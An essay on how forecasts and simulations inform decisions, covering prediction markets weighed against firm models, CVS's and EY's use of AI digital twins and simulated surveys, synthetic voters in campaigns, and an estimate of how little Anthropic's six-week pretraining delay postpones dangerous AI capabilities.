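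The author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and so has an interest in finding that markets fall short. Outsiders also can't easily see who uses market prices to make decisions. A shipping company that reroutes a tanker because of a market price has no reason to announce it, so the review relies mostly on trading volumes and media mentions. The review is better evidence that the exchanges neglect useful questions than that nobody acts on their prices.

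A 2026 teaching case from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business is about what a manager should do when a market disagrees with the firm's own model. An imaginary media analytics firm is advising advertisers on the morning of the Super Bowl. Its model gives Seattle a 57% chance of beating New England, while Kalshi's price has just jumped from 56% to 61% and Polymarket's is 63%. The manager decides to give the model and the market equal weight.

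Blending a 57% forecast that Seattle will win with a 63% forecast gives 60%, which matters to a client only if it changes their decision. Suppose an advertisement costs $58,000 and brings in $100,000 if Seattle wins, but nothing if it loses. The client should expect to lose $1,000 at 57% and gain $2,000 at 60%, so the blended forecast would lead them to buy the advertisement when the 57% forecast would not. With either forecast, they would buy it at $40,000 and decline it at $80,000.

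The Darden scholars say that there is no single right answer and that students should be able to defend their weights. A firm with past forecasts can do better by estimating the weights from them. At Ford, the combination that best fitted actual sales put a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the experts, so the experts evidently knew something that traders didn't. At Google, the experts' ranges added nothing useful to the market price. Asa Palley, who co-wrote the case, would give the market more weight after a sudden jump, which may reflect news that the model doesn't yet include, such as a quarterback's injury.

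### Why patients don't take their medicine

Simile's best-documented customer is CVS Health, which runs a large American pharmacy chain. Millions of patients never collect their prescriptions, and many others stop treatment too early. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026) reports that in 2025 CVS used Simile's digital twins to find out how to get people to take their medicine.

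According to the answers reported in Chain Drug Review's *CVS Health expands AI toolkit with generative patient simulations*, patients' trust in the pharmacy, their confidence in how it handles medicines, and convenience all affected whether they kept to their treatment. When CVS put follow-up questions to the digital twins of patients who had not, the responses described confusion, anxiety about when to refill a prescription, and earlier frustrations with the service.

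These answers are sensible, but an experienced pharmacist could probably have listed most of them. Park promised that simulation would find steps nobody would guess, but none of these is surprising. The simulation would have been more useful if it had shown which barrier keeps the most patients from their medicine, or how many more would refill a prescription if CVS removed that barrier.

CVS says research that used to take weeks now takes hours. *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (IT Brew, 2026) reports a CVS executive's claim that the simulations are 85–95% accurate compared with traditional studies. Simile's head of product gives a range of 85–99%. Both companies benefit from a high figure, because Simile sells the digital twins and CVS's venture arm has invested in Simile. Agreement with traditional studies shows only that the twins answer questions much as people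 do, and people may give the wrong reasons for skipping their pills.

The published figures for the data behind the twins match those for SocSci210, the collection of social-science experiments described earlier. This suggests that much of the data is unrelated to pharmacies.

Chain Drug Review gives no figure for how many more patients took their medicine as a result. CVS is unusually well placed to produce one because it records every prescription it fills. It could change its refill reminders for a random half of its patients and compare how many in each half came back for refills.

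### A survey that already had an answer

The accounting firm EY tested Aaru by having it recreate a survey EY had already completed. EY had spent six months questioning 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets. In August 2025, Aaru simulated the investors' answers in a day. Aaru says the test was blind, meaning it didn't see the results until its run was over. But EY (2025) had published some of them in May, including the finding that half of investors felt unprepared to pass on or inherit wealth. Aaru builds its populations partly from social media, so some of the published findings could have reached the simulation without anyone looking them up.

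Across 53 questions, the median Spearman correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.90. The correlation measures whether the simulation puts the answers in the right order of popularity, not whether its percentages are right. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of investors choose the four answers to a question, and the simulation gives 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. The correlation is 1, even though the percentages are off by an average of 7.5 points. Aaru reports an average difference of 7.1 points.

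The two companies go further and claim that where the simulation and the survey disagreed, the simulation was closer to what investors really do. Their main example, which Aaru's Ned Koh also cites, is the share of investors who would keep a parent's wealth manager. It was 82% in the survey, 43% in the simulation and 20–30% in industry studies. Aaru offers plausible reasons for the survey's error: people don't like to imagine a parent's death, the event may be decades away, and they may answer politely when a wealth manager is asking.

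Under this scoring, Aaru gets credit whether the simulation matches the survey or differs from it. A fairer test would involve listing in advance the questions the survey was likely to get wrong, then comparing the simulation with behaviour on all of them. The industry studies also predated the test, so 43% was not a forecast of something unknown.

Even an inaccurate 43% could lead to the right decision. A wealth manager with 1,000 clients would expect to lose 180 of their heirs according to the survey, 570 according to the simulation and 700–800 according to the industry studies. If it is worth getting to know the heirs whenever more than 300 are likely to leave, the manager should do so based on the simulation or the studies, but not based on the survey. A manager who had read the studies wouldn't have needed the simulation to make this decision.

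EY recommends simulation to wealth managers, and Aaru sells it, so neither was a neutral judge. The exercise also wasn't tied to any decision. It shows that Aaru can quickly produce a rough copy of an expensive survey, which is useful to a firm that would otherwise have no survey.

### Advice for officials and campaigns

Many forecasts never change a decision because nobody chose the question with a decision in mind. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) describes a June conference session at which Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, urged researchers to start with what policymakers want to know instead of with the academic literature. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, also blamed experts' vague language. "A distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and a famous expert has little to gain from giving a number that might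 prove wrong.

Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, judges disaster management by the harm it avoids. If 4,000 people die when 100,000 would have, she counts that as success. The 96,000 lives saved are a causal effect of disaster management, so an official can't calculate that figure from the probability of a hurricane. Kayyem wants predictions to inform officials until they make a decision, and a person to be responsible for what happens next.

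Political campaigns can also use simulated people in place of a focus group. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale explains the rules that he and his colleagues set out in a preprint, *Fake Plastic Voters*. They advise against using simulated groups to learn how voters make sense of politics, because researchers learn partly from the silences and embarrassment in a real group. They say a party may use simulated groups to test a message or a position, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. In their view, a party can use the groups for brainstorming but shouldn't use them to decide whether to join an alliance.

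Novelli prefers simulated populations that match the statistics of a real one. A persona invented by a chatbot tends towards the average and misses the outspoken people who influence others, while a digital twin of a real voter raises legal problems and needs a lot of computing. Matching the statistics is a sensible compromise on computing and privacy, but it doesn't remove the faults in how simulated people react, so the risk of the decision is the better of the two tests.

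In the opinion piece *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026), Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate. The answer arrives in minutes and sounds reasonable, so nobody may think to check it. Porter cites a study that compared simulated answers with a long-running American election survey. Of the statistical relationships estimated from the simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those among real people, and nearly a third of these, or about 15% of all the relationships, ran in the opposite direction. A campaign that used the simulated relationships to choose which voters to approach would sometimes pick exactly the wrong ones.

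### What a six-week delay delays

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial". A policymaker might want to know how much more time the delay would give the world to prepare for dangerous AI.

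*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate of how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, whose model tracks how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of the work. The median is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

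The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. If all progress stopped for 42 days, the capabilities would arrive 42 days later. If progress ran about 5–7% slower for those six weeks, they would arrive two to three days later. Someone who thinks that pretraining matters more, and that progress would run 25% slower without it, would get a delay of about ten days. The real model is more complicated, but the main assumption to debate is how much progress would slow without pretraining.

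It also matters that the delay happens only once. Lifland compares it with waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build better ones. These estimates assume the rule applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
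| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

So in this model, a repeated two-week wait does far more than a single six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this generous. Companies might also change how they release models internally in response, which would weaken the rule.

A prediction market on when dangerous capabilities will arrive could hardly have answered the policymaker's question. If moving the contract's deadline by a month changed its price by two percentage points, a delay of two or three days would change the price by less than a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from ordinary trading. The announcement might also move the price for other reasons, such as making traders think the next model is more powerful than they had expected.

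Nobody can check the estimate against events, and Anthropic made its decision before Lifland published. The estimate is most useful for the next decision, which is what the law should require. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and someone who accepts the model's assumptions has a reason to prefer such a period to further one-off delays.

### Using them together

Decision-makers can combine methods. They can use a simulation to narrow a long list of options, a small randomised trial to measure the effects of the best few, and then a market or an AI forecaster to watch for trouble. CVS says it has connected the first two steps by using simulations to decide which ideas to test on real customers. Ford combined a market with focus groups, which aren't randomised trials, and used no simulation.

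A pharmacy chain might begin the full sequence with 200 versions of a refill reminder and use the simulator to pick four. It would then send each of the four to 10,000 randomly chosen patients, and its usual reminder to another 10,000. If about 70% of patients normally refill their prescriptions, chance alone would rarely create a gap of more than 1.3 percentage points between two groups of that size. So if the rate is 73% with one of the new messages, the improvement is very likely real, whatever the simulator predicted.

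The company then adopts the new message, and employees bet on whether the refill rate for the whole year will be above 72%. People who worked on the message should probably stay out of the market, given how Google's project teams traded. If the price falls from 80% to 40% in March, managers have nine months to respond instead of waiting until January for the result.

The price won't show whether patients have started to ignore the message or something else has happened, such as a rise in the cost of their medicines. To find out, the company would have to keep sending the old reminder to a small random group. If refills fall by the same amount in both groups, the new message isn't the cause.
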